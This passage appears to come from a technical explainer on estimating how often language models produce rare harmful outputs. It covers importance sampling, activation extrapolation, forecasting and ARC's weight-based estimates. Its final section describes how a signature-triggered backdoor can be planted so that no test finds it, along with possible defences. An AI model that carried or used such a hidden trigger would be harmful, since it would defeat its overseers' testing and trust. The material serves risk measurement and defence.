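Prompts are also difficult for a solver to handle. The concolic tester PyCT handled small image transformers by letting one colour value vary, but a token can't be changed slightly the way a colour value can. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^140 possible 30-token prompts.

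Another obstacle is that no formula defines "gives no dangerous advice". A tester could replace this requirement with "the judge model scores the answer below 0.75", but the solver would then have to handle the judge as well, and a proof would show only that the judge's score always stays below 0.75.

Researchers therefore mostly estimate how often a failure occurs instead of trying to prove that it can't happen. Like symbolic execution, some of their methods use the network's weights to reason about inputs that nobody has run.

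### The probability of one rare token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem small enough to check. They used three language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or English words in random order. Given an input, each model returns the most likely next token. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input makes a model return one particular rare token.

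"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given token on random inputs. It ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to get nearly exact probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce a given one of these tokens even once.

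One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution and corrects for the change. Suppose the model returns the rare token only when three positions in the input hold three particular words, and each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there, so the token's probability is 10^−9. The tester draws inputs in which each of these words has a 1 in 2 chance, so one input in eight triggers the token. Each input that triggers it gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one, which is (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^−9. Since an eighth of the inputs get this weight and the rest count as zero, the average is 10^−9, which matches the original probability.

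The tester has to know which tokens to favour, and Wu and Hilton use the gradient to find them. Their simpler method adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. Their other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a failure without looking for an input that triggers it. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), runs the model on random inputs and records the 512 numbers from which the last step computes the scores. It splits each list of numbers into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs produce 4.3 billion artificial lists. Suppose the rare token needs an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The runs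 should contain about 6.6 of each, which gives about 43 successful combinations and an estimate of 10^−8, even though none of the inputs produced the token. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is zero for a perfect answer, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

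| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all three models, but none of the methods was accurate. On the four-layer model, the best method's loss was about what a tester would get by overestimating every probability elevenfold. The losses also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a real model wouldn't have.

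Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They also tried multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues had used on the collision network, but applied it to the model's internal numbers instead of its inputs. Its estimates were centred closest to the truth but varied more from token to token.

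The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. A tester may well prefer overestimates when the failure would be catastrophic.

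Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some triggers are practically impossible to find. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, even with a solver. But its outputs look random, so one can easily estimate the probability of any particular output as 2^−256.

### Harmful answers to a single prompt

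Real concerns usually involve whole answers, since a developer could filter out one bad token. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to complete answers. They add a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values, which makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They then sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The original model could also give each harmful answer in the sample, so the method produces examples of failures as well as an estimate of their probability.

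The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. One request asked how to make somebody feel inferior because of their gender. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^−12 with the original wording and 1.5 × 10^−3 with the worst rewording, which is 300 million times higher. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts.

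Importance sampling can also miss failures if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the unsafe version seldom writes one kind of harmful answer that the original does write, the few samples of that kind get very large weights. A run that includes none of them will give too low an estimate.

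Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause every few tokens, group the unfinished answers by the model's internal values, and copy answers in small groups while dropping some from large ones. They then reweight the answers so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average with any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. In a test on a small story-writing model, toxic stories had a probability of about 1.2 × 10^−5. The best grouping made each sample worth about two ordinary ones, while random grouping made it worth less than a fifth of one. Even with the best grouping, a run's typical error was larger than the probability itself.

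### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

These methods estimate the risk from one prompt, but a developer needs to know the risk from billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this larger risk from a small sample of prompts. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model shows the behaviour, instead of checking whether one answer does. These probabilities are useful even if every test passes, because a prompt with a probability of 10^−6 is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour than one with 10^−12.

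The forecast uses the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−6 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should then be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000, which is a probability of about 4 in 10,000. If the trend continues to a billion prompts, the worst one will produce the behaviour about 9 per cent of the time.

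Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample.

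The method assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a few thousand test prompts to billions takes about six. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because that takes a single run of the network, but a harmful answer could be worded in many other ways. When they sampled real answers in a smaller experiment, they correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

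Angell and colleagues made estimates for any harmful answer instead of the fixed sentence, and their forecasts agreed well with the results on held-out prompts. But they held out only about 2.3 times as many prompts as they used to make the forecasts, so this barely tested the extrapolation. They also split the rewordings at random, so both sets probably contained versions of most requests.

Forecasting is less like symbolic execution than importance sampling is. It supports conclusions about prompts that nobody has run, but only by extrapolating a trend in the outputs, and it doesn't find the prompt that would fail.

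### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its work as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what it hopes to gain with an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Measuring this directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about 3 million. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

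ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The algorithm must work by deduction from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition of this condition. A more ambitious version of the principle adds that finding the explanation takes at most a constant factor longer than training the network.

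*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that such estimates can beat sampling in a simple case. The networks have ordinary layers with random weights, and the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The method passes an approximate description of the whole distribution through the network, one layer at a time, without running any individual inputs.

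If a single neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a short calculation gives the average output of its ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to get within 1 per cent of this. For a whole layer, the method tracks the average of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together and, in more detailed versions, how groups of three or four do. It can calculate these exactly for the weighted sums but has to approximate them after the ReLUs.

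On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same amount of arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with an error below 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, which would nearly always contain no such event.

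None of this works on language models yet. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random networks, because it doesn't account for the structure that training creates. They expect that a method for trained networks will probably need information about how training produced the weights. Text is also much harder to describe than a bell curve. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the wider plan "an ambitious bet".

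This method is the closest in this section to symbolic execution, because it uses the weights to derive a result that covers all inputs. But it gives an estimate rather than the guaranteed limit a verifier gives, and it doesn't produce a failing input.

### Planted failures that tests can't find

Someone could also deliberately build a failure into a network and keep its trigger secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to use digital signatures to plant such a backdoor in any model. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the network gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it behaves as before.

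A tester who can run the network but can't see inside it would have to forge a valid signature to trigger the backdoor. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the trigger, whether the tester uses random inputs, mutation or any other efficient search. Forecasting doesn't help either, because the network responds normally even to an almost valid signature, so its outputs show no trend towards the failure. An estimate of the trigger's probability on ordinary inputs would correctly be close to zero, but the attacker can send the trigger at any time.

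A tester who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures, since signature checking serves no purpose in a normal network, but this wouldn't reveal a trigger. To find one, a solver would have to forge a signature, so it would almost certainly run out of time.

The paper's result for testers who can read the weights is narrower. It covers specific training algorithms that begin by choosing random features, which are fixed random calculations on the input. An attacker who secretly controls these random choices can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The paper doesn't settle whether reading the weights of a language model trained in the usual way would reveal a backdoor. It also doesn't imply that accidental failures are this hard to find, because ordinary training has no secret key that would hide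 them.

ARC has studied a formal definition of backdoors from the defender's side in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If a signature in the prompt triggers the backdoor, a company could reword each prompt slightly before the model reads it, because changing even one character usually makes a signature invalid. An attacker who expected this could use a signature format that survives small changes. The company would then have to alter the prompts more, which would make the answers somewhat worse.
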